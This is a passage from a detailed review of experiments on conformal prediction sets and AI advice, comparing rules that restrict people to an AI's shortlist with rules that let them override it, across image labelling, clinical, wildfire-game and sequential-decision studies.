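The same counts are compatible with either design being more accurate, but they rule out one way lenient enforcement might have been more accurate, because successful overrides were not the larger group. If they had been, strict enforcement could have been more accurate only by changing how people chose within the set. The accuracy curves are stronger evidence because they show the total effect of the rule, including any change in how carefully people chose when they could not go outside the set.

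Since both versions covered the same photographs and sets, the data could also give an estimate of q. For the sets that contained the right answer, one would subtract the success rate in the lenient version from the rate in the strict version, then divide the difference by the share of lenient participants who left those sets. This gives q if the people who stayed chose alike under both rules. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez have published all their data as ImageNet16H-PS, so other researchers can make this estimate and also calculate the size of the accuracy gap.

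Empty sets help explain why strict enforcement did well even at fairly high alpha. At a target coverage of 70%, 30 sets in every 100 miss the right answer. If 20 of those 30 sets are empty, the strict rule forces an error in only the other ten cases. Of the 80 non-empty sets, 70 contain the right answer, or 87.5%.

In this experiment, the share of non-empty sets that contained the correct answer could hardly fall much below 85% at any alpha, because a non-empty set always includes the classifier's top label, which is right 84.8% of the time overall. The top label is probably right more often on the photographs that still have a non-empty set at high alpha, because the classifier is most confident about those. Suppose people who leave a set that missed the answer are right as often as people who leave a set that contained it would have been if they had stayed. Lenient enforcement can then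 give better accuracy only if people leave the sets that missed the answer at least 5.6 times as often as the sets that contained it. Participants would have needed to be very good at telling when the classifier had failed, on photographs that were too noisy for them to recognise about a quarter of the time.

### Set size and difficulty

The experiment also tested whether people choose better from smaller sets, the main intended benefit of narrowing. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez divided the photographs into five equal groups by how often people got them right. Within each group, they compared success at different set sizes, using only sets that contained the right answer. For all but the easier photographs, people did better with smaller sets. This was also true for the more accurate and less accurate halves of the participants separately.

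Set size seems to matter most on difficult photographs. The accuracy axis is marked from 0.3 to 0.6 for the hardest fifth of photographs, but only from 0.90 to 0.96 for the middle fifth. People are right nine times out of ten on photographs of medium difficulty even with many options, so a shorter list can improve their accuracy only a little.

People's overrides are also least likely to be right on difficult photographs. A person who barely recognises the animal has a weak basis for rejecting dog, cat and bear in favour of elephant. If the noise confuses the classifier on the same photographs, the sets will tend to miss the right answer when people are least able to supply it, which would keep successful overrides rare. Lenient enforcement would have a better chance if the sets missed because of a fault in the classifier alone, on pictures that are clear to people.

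These results come from the strict version, but they don't by themselves show that it is better than the lenient one. A lenient system offers the same short list, and someone who chooses from it can benefit just as much.

### Finding the best alpha with real answers

A strict system still needs a good alpha, and the researchers tested how quickly they could find one while people were already using the system. They measured regret, the number of correct answers lost compared with using the best alpha from the start. With 120 candidates and 1,080 photographs, a method that tried each alpha equally often would collect only nine answers for each.

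Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez began with two standard methods. Successive elimination tries all the candidate values of alpha in turn and drops those that fall clearly behind. UCB1 always tries the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate, so it keeps trying uncertain candidates until there is enough evidence against them. They then built improved versions of both, which use one answer to infer what would have happened at other values of alpha. These versions rely on counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that an expert who succeeds with one set would also succeed with a smaller set that still contains the right answer.

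A third pair of methods did not assume counterfactual monotonicity. They used only two inferences, that a person would give the same answer to the same set and that she would answer wrongly if a non-empty set left out the right answer. Over 30 runs, the methods that used inferences had lower regret than the standard ones, and those that assumed counterfactual monotonicity had the lowest.

The researchers also proved an upper bound on regret for successive elimination. With m candidate values of alpha, the bound grows with the square root of m for the standard method and with the square root of the logarithm of m for the improved one. For 120 candidates, these factors are about 11 and 2, ignoring constants. The improved version of UCB1 had even lower regret in the experiment, but the researchers have no such proof for it.

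The values of alpha found in this way also gave higher accuracy than the value chosen by the earlier method of Straitouri and colleagues, which predicts people's choices from the labels they confuse when working alone. That method had performed well with simulated experts who behaved exactly as its model predicted. Real participants evidently did not follow the model closely enough, so a designer who can collect answers from people using actual prediction sets has good reason to do so.

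To test how much depended on monotonicity, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez removed any link between set size and success for some photographs. They did this by shuffling the successes and failures among all the answers given with sets that contained the right label. Even when they did this for every photograph, the alpha found by the improved UCB1 gave an accuracy only 3.8% lower than the best alpha. An error in the assumption would therefore not have ruined the search on these photographs. The test used only strict answers, so it doesn't show how well a lenient system could be tuned.

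### Limits of the experiment

The participants were almost nine percentage points less accurate than the classifier. This favours strict enforcement, because people who disagree with a better classifier will usually be wrong. The result could differ for professionals who outperform the system, especially if they have information that it lacks. The experiment also used only one classifier, one random calibration sample and one of ImageNet16H's four noise levels. The other noise levels might give different results, since people would be right more often on clearer pictures and the classifier's advantage might change.

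The participants had little at stake. They received £9 an hour, and the paper mentions no bonus for correct answers, so they may have overridden sets on a first impression. A pathologist who disagrees with a list of diagnoses can look at the slide again, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these could make her overrides more accurate. But she might also be more reluctant to abandon a wrong first opinion than someone labelling pictures of trucks. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

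All errors also counted equally. Calling a cat a dog cost as much as calling an airplane a knife, and neither had consequences.

Coverage was probably also close to its target, because the calibration photographs were a random sample from the same collection as the rest. The experiment therefore gives no evidence on how the two designs compare when coverage falls below its target. The researchers assume that the data come from one fixed distribution and the calibration labels are correct, and they leave changes in the data and ambiguous labels to future work. They also call for tests of counterfactual monotonicity in other classification tasks.

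Each photograph was a separate decision, so a wrong answer never made the next question harder. A later experiment used a wildfire game to test restricting people's choices over a series of connected decisions.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe their result as one about agency, by which they mean the answers a person is allowed to give. They report no measure of whether participants felt restricted, accepted the rule or wanted to keep using the system. A paid participant who dislikes a strict questionnaire can tolerate it for about 70 photographs, but a radiologist would have to work under the same rule every day.

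## Experiments in which people could answer outside the set

The direct experiment left open how often people override a set, but three studies that used only lenient enforcement give some idea. In these studies, people nearly always answered from the set. Only one of them looked separately at sets that did not contain the right answer, and people mostly answered from those too.

### How often people left the set

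Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants named an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Each task had 10 or 20 possible labels, and 50 people did each one with conformal prediction sets. The screen showed the set and its coverage, then the right answer after each response. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy.

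People who saw conformal sets chose a label outside the set for 5% of the photographs, 8% of the comments and 1% of the names. These rates were close to those at which the stated coverage implied that the sets would omit the correct label, which were about 6%, 8% and 2%. People who saw a fixed list of three labels chose outside it a little less often than its stated coverage would justify. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of conformal sets helps people see which ones to trust.

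However, the two rates could match even if people rejected sets that contained the right answer. Someone who reads that 8% of sets are wrong may reject about 8% of them without knowing which ones are wrong. Psychologists have seen similar behaviour, called probability matching, in guessing games where people would do better by always choosing the more likely outcome. The paper doesn't report how often answers outside the set were correct, so readers can't tell whether this happened in the trial.

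The researchers also repeated the photograph task with a weaker classifier and a stated coverage of about 80%. Adherence was again close to coverage, so people answered outside the set roughly one time in five. This suggests that override rates rise when coverage falls, at least when people know it has fallen. These participants saw the new coverage on the screen and the right answer after every question, but a doctor whose system became less reliable without warning would have neither piece of information.

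Zhang and colleagues divided 600 participants into four groups. One group saw prediction sets. The other three saw, respectively, no predictions, the classifier's top label, and its top ten labels, with a probability for each label shown. Everyone labelled 16 photographs from a collection with 1,000 possible labels. Four of the photographs were undistorted, and 12 had heavy blur, frost or snow that the calibration photographs lacked. Participants earned $4 plus 25 cents for each right answer.

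Participants could answer outside the set by typing a label into a box, searching a tree of categories by keyword, or clicking a suggested label and exploring its neighbours in the tree. This took more effort than pressing another button, which probably discouraged some overrides.

Zhang and colleagues measured adherence by counting the people who took every answer from the set. About 90% did so on the four undistorted photographs, but only 48% did on the 12 distorted ones. Much of this drop comes from the number of photographs, since 12 answers give a person three times as many chances to leave the set as four. If the answers within each group were independent and equally likely to come from the set, adherence per answer would be about 97% on the undistorted photographs and 94% on the distorted ones.

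The next table compares adherence with the coverage of the sets people saw. Values marked "inferred" are calculated from published averages. The inferred values for Zhang and colleagues also depend on assuming equal, independent chances.

| Study and task | Coverage | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Cresswell and colleagues, photographs | 94% | 95% |
| Same study, comments | 92% | 92% |
| Same study, names | 98% | 99% |
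| Zhang and colleagues, undistorted photographs | 95% | about 97% (inferred) |
| Same study, distorted photographs | 95% | about 94% (inferred) |
| Babbar and colleagues, second experiment | 80% | about 99% (inferred) |

Coverage stayed at 95% on the distorted photographs because of how Zhang and colleagues selected them. Across their wider collection, the same distortions cut coverage to between 72% and 91%. The experiment therefore shows how people use sets on unfamiliar-looking pictures, but it hardly tests whether they notice when a set omits the correct answer.

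On the distorted photographs, people with prediction sets were right 63% of the time, compared with 38% for people without predictions and 52% for the classifier's top label. With 95% coverage, sets that omitted the right label can account for at most five of the 37 percentage points of error. In the other 32 or more, the set included the right label but people didn't choose it. The sets for the harder distorted photographs were long, averaging 30 labels in one group of pictures and 91 in another, so the right label was easy to overlook.

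### When the set held only wrong labels

The second experiment by Babbar and colleagues is the most informative about overrides, although it was small. Sixty people in two groups labelled 15 pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One group saw a prediction set for every picture. The researchers deliberately included three pictures whose sets held only wrong labels. One showed a forest, and its set was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard.

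On those three pictures, 93.3% of answers still came from the set, and all of them were wrong. If the group had 30 people, as the description implies, that is 84 of 90 answers, with the other six coming from outside the set.

The few people who answered outside the set may have done well. Their group was right on 67% of answers across all 15 pictures and 81% across the other 12, which implies about 11% on the three pictures. That is more than the 6.7% of answers that lay outside the sets, and only rounding can explain the difference. If both figures use the same answers, they are compatible only if all six answers outside the sets were right. Six answers on three hand-picked pictures are very weak evidence about skill, but they are consistent with people answering outside the set only when they clearly recognised the picture.

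On the 12 pictures whose sets contained the right answer, 81% of answers were right and 18.9% were wrong labels from the set. That leaves 0.1% for wrong answers from outside the set. Because the averages are rounded, the actual share could be as high as about 0.6%.

The other group saw smaller sets for the same 12 pictures, and these also contained the right answer. People in this group were right 88% of the time and picked a wrong label from the set 6.3% of the time. Mistaken overrides made up the remaining 6% or so, again calculated from rounded averages. Smaller sets exclude the first choices of more people, which led to more mistaken overrides, but accuracy still rose because the smaller sets prevented a larger number of wrong choices from within the set.

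The wording probably explains part of the high adherence. Participants read that the classifier was "90% sure that the true answer is in" the list. This is the misreading of coverage described earlier, and 90% was also too high for these 15 pictures, since three of the sets did not contain the true answer.

Hullman and colleagues describe a rule that shows how strongly such a statement could keep people's answers inside the set. A person starts with her own view of how plausible each label is. She then gives the labels in the set a total probability equal to the stated coverage and the remaining labels a total of alpha, dividing each total in proportion to her original view.

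Suppose she sees a set containing dog, cat and bear, with 90% coverage, but is almost certain that the picture shows an elephant. Under the rule, elephant gets a probability of at most 0.1 and the most likely of the three listed animals gets at least 0.3, so she chooses from the set however sure she was about the elephant. She could prefer a label outside the set only if the set had more than nine labels at 90% coverage, or more than 19 at 95%. Someone who reasoned correctly would also ask whether being so certain about the elephant makes this set likely to be one that leaves out the true label.

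Nobody has shown that participants follow this rule, and a few clearly don't, since they answered outside the five-label sets. But the rule predicts that people will adhere strongly to short lists, even those that omit the correct answer.

People seem more willing to reject a single wrong label than a set that leaves out the right one. In the first experiment by Babbar and colleagues, 15 people saw only the classifier's top label for 18 pictures, and it was wrong for six of them. They were right 76% of the time. Even if they got the other 12 all right, they must have corrected the classifier in at least 28% of their answers on those six. The comparison with the three sets that left out the right label is loose because the pictures differed. A single wrong label may be easier to reject than a list in which at least one item looks plausible.

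Zhang and colleagues report a similar case, a group of hard, distorted photographs for which the classifier's top label was always wrong. Using a statistical model, they estimate accuracy at 17% for people who saw that label and 24% for people who saw no prediction. Some people who saw the label corrected it, but others apparently gave up right answers they would have found alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a wrong suggestion can serve as a clue by counting the steps in the label tree between each answer and the correct label. On one group of hard undistorted photographs, the top label was right for four pictures in ten. People who saw it were about as accurate as people without predictions, but their answers were on average 1.8 steps from the correct label instead of 2.4. They may have used the suggestion as a clue, but copying a wrong label that was close to the right one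 would give the same result.

### Groups for which the sets work badly

Being free to answer outside the set should matter most where the classifier is weak. In the photograph task of Cresswell and colleagues, the classifier did badly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones. People with prediction sets tended to do worse on these objects than people without help. They could choose any label and saw the correct answer after each picture, but they still didn't learn when to ignore the system.

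In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) followed this up with preregistered trials on three tasks. Participants again chose from all the labels. The researchers measured how much the sets raised accuracy over unaided work for each group of cases, then compared the gains across groups. If accuracy rose by 12 percentage points for one group and 4 for another, the disparity would be 8 points.

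Sets with ordinary conformal calibration helped some groups more than others, and calibrating separately for each group to equalize coverage increased the disparity. Raising coverage for a difficult group requires putting more labels in its sets, and people choose less well from longer lists. The easier group gets shorter lists and benefits more. The researchers therefore recommend aiming for similar set sizes across groups instead of equal coverage.

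This recommendation may not apply under strict enforcement, where low coverage for a group forces errors. Equal coverage therefore has a benefit there that it lacks under lenient enforcement. The trials had no strict condition, so they don't show whether this benefit would outweigh the disadvantage of longer lists.

### Withholding the set

Babbar and colleagues tried to avoid misleading people by showing no set for some pictures. Their classifier has an extra output that leaves the picture to the person, and it learns to use this output on pictures the person is likely to label correctly. A training setting controls how often it does so.

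The system then calibrates its sets using only the pictures it would keep. In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, suppose it hands over the two photographs with the highest scores, 0.80 and 0.93. Seven scores remain, so at an alpha of 0.2 the cut-off position is 8 × 0.8 = 6.4, which rounds up to 7. The cut-off is therefore the seventh score, 0.65. If the system keeps the noisy photograph, its set shrinks from dog, cat and bear to dog alone. The coverage guarantee still holds, but only for cases in which the system shows a set.

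On CIFAR-100, handing over 20% of the pictures reduced the average set size from 3.75 labels to 2.36. Handing over cases also leaves fewer calibration examples, so coverage varies more from one calibration sample to another. Babbar and colleagues estimate that a designer who hands over a fifth of cases needs about 25% more calibration examples to compensate.

In the second experiment, the group with smaller sets used this version of the system. They saw no set for the three pictures whose ordinary sets held only wrong labels. Instead, they read that the classifier was unsure and was leaving the decision to them to avoid misleading them. Their overall accuracy was 76%, compared with 67% for the group that always saw a set.

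The published averages imply that people who saw no set named the three pictures correctly about 28% of the time, although rounding allows anything from 24% to 33%. People who saw the misleading sets were right only about 7% of the time, even though they could give any answer. Most people who could have named these pictures alone therefore failed to do so after seeing a wrong set, so withholding the set protected them much better than letting them ignore it.

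The experiment makes the method look better than it would be in use, because the researchers chose three pictures on which the method withheld a set that was wrong. A real system can't identify which sets are wrong, so it will sometimes withhold a helpful set and sometimes show a misleading one. The researchers also picked the other 12 pictures because the new sets were smaller than the old ones.

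Long sets may be worth withholding even when they contain the right answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the sets for the hard distorted photographs averaged 91 labels and included the right one for nine of the ten pictures. People's estimated accuracy was 51% with the sets and 52% without any predictions.

### Trust and usefulness

Babbar and colleagues asked participants to rate the predictions and their own confidence from 1 to 10 after each picture, and their trust in the system at the end. The two experiments used different people and pictures, so the ratings are comparable only within each experiment.

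| | First experiment: top label only | First experiment: prediction set | Second experiment: set always shown | Second experiment: set sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% | 67% | 76% |
| Usefulness | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Trust | 5.9 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Confidence in own answers | 7.2 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

In the first experiment, people trusted sets more than single labels and found them more useful, but they were no more accurate when using sets. The difference in usefulness came mainly from difficult pictures, where people rated sets 7.3 and single labels 5.3. On easy pictures, the ratings were almost the same.

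The choice of pictures favoured the sets. According to the captions, every set in this experiment contained the right answer, but the top label was wrong for six pictures. People who noticed this would trust the sets more. With 15 people in each group, the experiment also had little chance of detecting a modest difference in accuracy.

In the second experiment, people who had seen misleading or longer sets were nine percentage points less accurate than the other group, but almost exactly as confident. They apparently didn't realise how much worse they were doing. This weakens the case for lenient enforcement, because people who don't doubt their answers have no reason to look outside the set.

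After the last photograph, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to have the same kind of predictions in another round. People with prediction sets offered $1.78 on average, compared with $1.84 for the top ten labels and $1.70 for the top label. Offers were similar for all three displays and varied widely between people. The prediction sets had raised participants' expected bonus by only about $0.98 over unaided work, well below the average offer for them.

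In the group with prediction sets, about 39% of participants said they looked at the suggestions first and then judged them, while about 23% said they formed their own view and then checked it against the set. Only about 1% said they relied entirely on themselves. Those who looked at the set first may never have thought of an answer outside it, so being free to give one would have made little difference to them.

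These ratings don't measure how people feel about being restricted to a set, because participants in all three studies were free to answer outside it. A participant can rate her trust in a set 8 out of 10 and still object to a rule that makes her choose from it.

### What these studies imply about a strict rule

None of these studies included a strict version, so researchers cannot use them to estimate the q in the break-even condition or to tell whether the people who answered from the set would have chosen differently if they had been required to stay within it. Researchers can learn both only by giving some people a strict version.

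The override rate limits how much a strict rule could change accuracy, assuming that people who choose from the set would pick the same label under both designs. In the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, a strict rule could have raised or lowered accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points on photographs, 8 on comments and 1 on names. The largest gain would require every override to be wrong and everyone who overrode to find the right label inside the set.

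Neither design prevents most of the errors people made in these studies. On the comments, people with prediction sets were wrong 41% of the time. Even if every override was a mistake and everyone was wrong whenever the set lacked the right answer, those cases would account for only about 16 of the 41 percentage points. In the remaining cases, at least 25 points or so, people chose a wrong answer from a set that contained the right one. Better or smaller sets could reduce these errors, but forbidding answers outside the set would not, unless it changed how people chose within it.

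In the data from Babbar and colleagues, people shown the larger sets made almost no mistaken overrides, so strict enforcement would have corrected almost nothing. It would also have blocked the few right answers that people gave on the three pictures whose sets missed the correct answer. With the smaller sets, about 6% of answers were mistaken overrides, and a strict rule would have corrected some of them. The result for the larger sets contrasts with the direct experiment, where mistaken overrides outnumbered successful ones, but it comes from only 15 chosen pictures.

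When people see only a single label, a strict rule would make their accuracy equal the classifier's, so its effect can be calculated without a new experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that people shown only the top label were 74% accurate on undistorted photographs and 59% accurate on distorted ones. The classifier alone scored 73% and 52%. Forcing people to accept its label would therefore have made almost no difference on the undistorted photographs and lowered accuracy by about seven points on the distorted ones.

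This is some of the clearest evidence in favour of letting people override the AI, but the classifier had become much worse on the new images and gave single suggestions instead of prediction sets. People would have much less to correct with sets that keep 95% coverage.

### Evidence from doctors

There is much less evidence on professionals. No reader study, in which clinicians assess a fixed collection of cases, appears to have measured how often doctors override conformal prediction sets. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews from 2022 in which clinicians described how they would use such sets. The uses included ruling out a dangerous condition before starting a treatment that could harm a patient who had it, and identifying patients who should stay in hospital because a serious condition was still possible.

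In both cases the doctor acts on the whole list and may never choose one label from it. Requiring her to pick a diagnosis from the set would not suit the tool's purpose, and adherence would be hard to define. She might think the most likely diagnosis is harmless but still keep the patient in hospital because the set includes a more serious one.

The closest recent experiment used a single suggestion. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to judge which of seven categories of cause explained a patient's hoarseness, using voice recordings and other information available before anyone examines the larynx. One to two weeks later, the clinicians saw the same cases with their first answers and an AI system's assessment, and could keep or change their choice.

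Across 800 assessments, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Clinicians changed 99 wrong answers to right ones and 43 right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Hou and colleagues found no clear sign that clinicians were selective about when to adopt the suggestion. Some of the improvement may come from looking at each case a second time, because every clinician did the unaided round first.

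The clinicians followed the system much less than the online participants followed their prediction sets. The reported changes imply that the system was right in about 67% of the assessments. If the clinicians had always accepted its category, they would have been about ten percentage points more accurate than they were with free choice. However, they had the same information as the system, so they had no private knowledge that might justify an override.

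The result is different for precancerous or malignant lesions, the most serious category. Clinicians identified 75.0% of them after seeing the suggestion, up from 53.9%. The system's category alone identified 74.3% in the full test set, so requiring clinicians to accept it would probably not have found more of these lesions. A separate alert flagged 85.7%, but the clinicians never saw it. The researchers had set that alert to favour catching cancers over avoiding false alarms.

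## Sequential decisions: restricted actions and advice that can be refused

In the photograph experiments, a wrong answer had no effect on the next question. But in many expert tasks, each choice changes the situation that follows. A doctor who picks the wrong drug in March may see a sicker patient in April. If a strict rule excludes the right drug, or a doctor mistakenly overrides the advice under a lenient rule, the harm includes everything that later goes wrong as a result.

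Small error rates also add up over a sequence. If the set leaves out the best action at 5% of steps, and the steps are independent, about 64% of 20-step tasks contain at least one such error. The same calculation applies to a person who rejects a good set 5% of the time. Losing the best action does almost no harm when the second-best is nearly as good, but at a critical step it can ruin the whole task. The break-even condition for single decisions would therefore need to weight each error by its later consequences, which are much harder to measure than the number of right answers.

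### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested strict enforcement on linked decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They released the paper in October 2025 and the conference version in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

Their participants fought a wildfire on a map of 100 forest tiles, each of them healthy, burning or burnt. On each turn, the player clicks one burning tile, which puts out the fire and leaves the tile burnt. Fires that nobody puts out can spread to neighbouring tiles, and they die after three turns. Each healthy tile shows between one and nine trees. A tile with five trees has a 50% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour, so with two burning neighbours its chance is 75%. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

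The AI agent is a neural network that learned the game from 150,000 simulated rounds. For every burning tile, it estimates how well the game will go if the player puts out that tile next. The system uses these estimates to choose a set of actions, which takes the place of the prediction set. Tiles outside the set look faded, and players cannot click them.

A number called epsilon, between 0 and 1, controls how much choice the player has. The system first rescales the agent's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then adds a small random boost, averaging about 0.008, to every score except the best. A tile stays available if its boosted score is within epsilon of the best score. Suppose four tiles are burning, with rescaled scores of 1 for tile A, 0.95 for B, 0.75 for C and 0 for D.

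| Epsilon | Score a tile needs after the boost | Tiles the player can choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | A, plus B about a third of the time |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | A, B |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D |

A higher epsilon gives people more freedom, unlike a higher alpha, which gives them smaller sets. Epsilon also has no coverage guarantee, so the best tile is not guaranteed to be available at a chosen rate.

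Rescaling can make the rule strict on turns when the choice hardly matters. If the system rescales the scores on each turn, the best tile always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0, however close the agent's estimates are. Three tiles with nearly identical estimates could get scaled scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and an epsilon of 0.1 would then leave the player only one tile. Straitouri and colleagues use the same epsilon throughout a game and suggest that different values for different situations might work better.

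The random boost makes it easier to find a good epsilon. With the boost, tile B's chance of appearing rises gradually with epsilon, rather than B appearing suddenly when epsilon reaches 0.05. Average results therefore also change gradually, so games played at one epsilon help estimate the results at nearby values. The researchers' search method tests the middle of each half of the range, drops any part that does clearly worse, and splits what remains. It found good values with fewer games than a method that spread its tests evenly. The illustrated run still had a budget of 30,000 games drawn from the recorded results, nearly twice as many as people actually played.

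### How restricted players did

The researchers recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, and each played ten games, for 16,000 in total. The experiment covered about 40 values of epsilon, with 400 games at each. Each person received a random mix of these values, so differences in skill should largely average out, which was less certain in the one-shot image experiment. Players earned £9 an hour, and the top 10% earned double.

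The average reward at the best epsilon was 29.65% higher than when people played with every tile available, and 2.31% higher than when the AI agent played alone. Epsilon values around 0.1, which make the rule fairly tight, gave the best results.

The reward counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so these percentages presumably describe reductions in damage. If unrestricted players lost 40 tiles, for example, restricted players would lose about 28.1 and the agent about 28.8. On these figures, the agent alone would achieve more than nine-tenths of the restricted players' improvement over unrestricted players. Still, people choosing among the agent's preferred tiles did slightly better than the agent did with its first choice.

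That advantage was statistically significant in a comparison that pooled epsilon values from 0.08 to 0.12. But the researchers seem to have used the same games to pick the best epsilon and to measure its benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit somewhat. The exaggeration could matter for a lead of 2.31%, but it can't explain a gain of nearly 30%.

Straitouri and colleagues argue that a well-tuned system should never do worse on average than the person or the agent alone. The designer can reproduce either case, since an epsilon of 1 leaves the person free to choose any action and an epsilon near 0 leaves only the agent's choice.

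### The missing lenient version

When epsilon is 1, no tile is faded, so players learn nothing about how the agent rates the tiles. At the best epsilon, they learn which tiles the agent rates highly and can't choose any others. The 29.65% gain therefore combines the effect of seeing the agent's shortlist with the effect of being restricted to it. The researchers didn't test a version that faded the same tiles but still let people click them, which they would have needed to separate the two effects.

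The information in the set might explain most of the gain by itself. In the lenient photograph experiments, people usually answered from the set, and wildfire players might also have stuck to the bright tiles without being forced. But the result would depend on when players overrode the set as well as how often. Someone who overrode it on 5% of turns would do so about once in a 20-turn game, and a single bad override near the edge of a dense forest could undo a lot of good play.

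The unrestricted games may also be an imperfect measure of unaided play. Because people played at several values of epsilon, some had seen which tiles the agent preferred before they reached a game with every tile available. The experiment understates the system's benefit if they learned from this, and overstates it if the changing rules confused them.

The agent also had the same information about the game as the players, so the results don't show how much a strict rule would worsen the decisions of a disaster-response officer who knows about crew or equipment shortages that are missing from the AI's data. The researchers call the task a toy game and ask for studies of real sequential decisions.

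### When good advice makes people worse off

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person making a sequence of decisions who follows each AI recommendation with a certain probability and otherwise does what she would usually do. They show that an algorithm designed for someone who always follows its advice can leave such a person worse off than no algorithm at all.

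Their small example can be read as a doctor choosing between an old treatment and a new one. The old treatment is worth 0.5. The new one is worth 0.55 if she follows it up as the algorithm recommends, but −0.45 if she follows it up in her usual way. If she always follows the algorithm's recommendations, recommending the new treatment is clearly right.

Suppose she follows 90% of recommendations. In 10% of cases she stays with the old treatment, which has a value of 0.5. In the rest she starts the new one, and her follow-up is right 90% of the time, so the average value is 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.45. Overall she gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 she would get with no advice. The recommendations help only if she follows them more than 95% of the time.

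Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a version in which the doctor's usual follow-up is better than the one the algorithm recommends. In this version, the new treatment is worth 1.55 if she follows it up in her usual way.

| Adherence at each step | Average value if her usual follow-up is worse | Average value if her usual follow-up is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.775 |
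| 90% | 0.455 | 0.635 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| 100% | 0.550 | 0.550 |

A strict rule that allowed only the recommended action would give the results in the bottom row. These are the best results in the middle column, but in the right-hand column any adherence between 5% and 100% does better. The outcome depends on how good the person's own habits are in the situations the algorithm leads her into, and she may have little experience of those.

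Enforcing only part of a sequence can be worse than enforcing all of it or none of it. Suppose a hospital requires the new treatment but leaves the follow-up to the doctor. If her usual follow-up is worse than the recommended one, and she chooses the recommended one half the time, the average value falls to 0.05. If she could refuse the advice at both steps, the average would be 0.275, because she would often stay with the old treatment.

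Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's remedy is to choose recommendations with the expected adherence in mind. In the first version of the example, the algorithm would recommend the old treatment unless adherence was above 95%. They prove that advice chosen this way never does worse than the person's usual practice, and that its results never get worse as adherence rises. The proof assumes that the designer knows how often people adhere, what they do otherwise and how the task works. When decisions don't affect each other, as with a series of unrelated patients, partial adherence lowers the benefit of advice but doesn't change which advice is best.

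In their simulation of a machine that wears out, the operator's habit was never to repair it. Advice designed for an operator who always follows it was still the best when the operator followed it at least 88% of the time. At lower rates, its return could be as much as 13.34% below that of advice adjusted for the adherence rate.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, by Dieckow and Murena (2026), contains an even simpler example. Going left always earns 0.5. Going right leads to another choice, where one direction earns 1 and the other loses 1. The best plan is to go right and then take the direction that earns 1. Without help, a beginner goes left. If she reached the second choice, she would pick at random and earn 0 on average.

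Suppose the assistant always suggests the best action and the beginner accepts with probability *a*. She reaches the second choice with probability *a* and earns *a* on average there, so her expected reward is *a*² + (1 − *a*)/2. This is 0.44 at *a* = 0.3, below the 0.5 she would earn alone, and 0.74 at *a* = 0.8. These suggestions help only if she accepts more than half the time.

The break-even rates of 50% here and 95% for the doctor are both calculated as the value of the safe route minus the value of the risky route after a refusal, divided by the difference in value between following the risky route correctly and refusing partway. This is 0.5/1 for the beginner and 0.95/1 for the doctor. The worse the outcome of refusing partway, the closer adherence has to be to perfect before ambitious advice is worth giving.

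Dieckow and Murena propose an assistant that estimates from a user's actions how often she accepts suggestions and what she does otherwise. In simulations of a user walking across a grid, this assistant did much better than one that always suggested the best action when users accepted at most 30% of suggestions. In separate tests, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated acceptance. In another version, where acceptance fell over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical moments. All the users were simulated, so the work shows that optimal suggestions can do harm but not how often they harm real people.

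Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which professional merchants at a car parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, reducing profitability by 5.77%. But their overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool may have had little past data, and lowered it for products in decline. A strict rule would have helped on average, but it would also have prevented the overrides that raised profitability.

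### Tips in a virtual kitchen

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested advice that people could refuse. Participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk managed a virtual kitchen that had to serve four burgers as quickly as possible. Virtual workers chopped, cooked and plated the burgers at different speeds. Giving a slow worker a job could cause a delay later, but so could leaving that worker idle.

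In the harder of two versions, players had two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef. The researchers randomly divided 1,011 people into four groups for those last four rounds. One group got no tip. Another got the tip "Server should cook twice" from an algorithm that looked for the change most likely to improve players' results. A third got the tip most popular with earlier players, to have the server cook once. The last got a tip to have the sous-chef plate twice, from a simpler algorithm that copied frequent moves in optimal play.

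| Tip | Average steps in the final round (the best possible is 34) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Server cooks twice | 37.1 |
| Server cooks once | 37.6 |
| Sous-chef plates twice | 38.4 |

The average gain from the best tip looks modest, but 19% of the players who saw it reached the optimal 34 steps, compared with under 1% in every other group.

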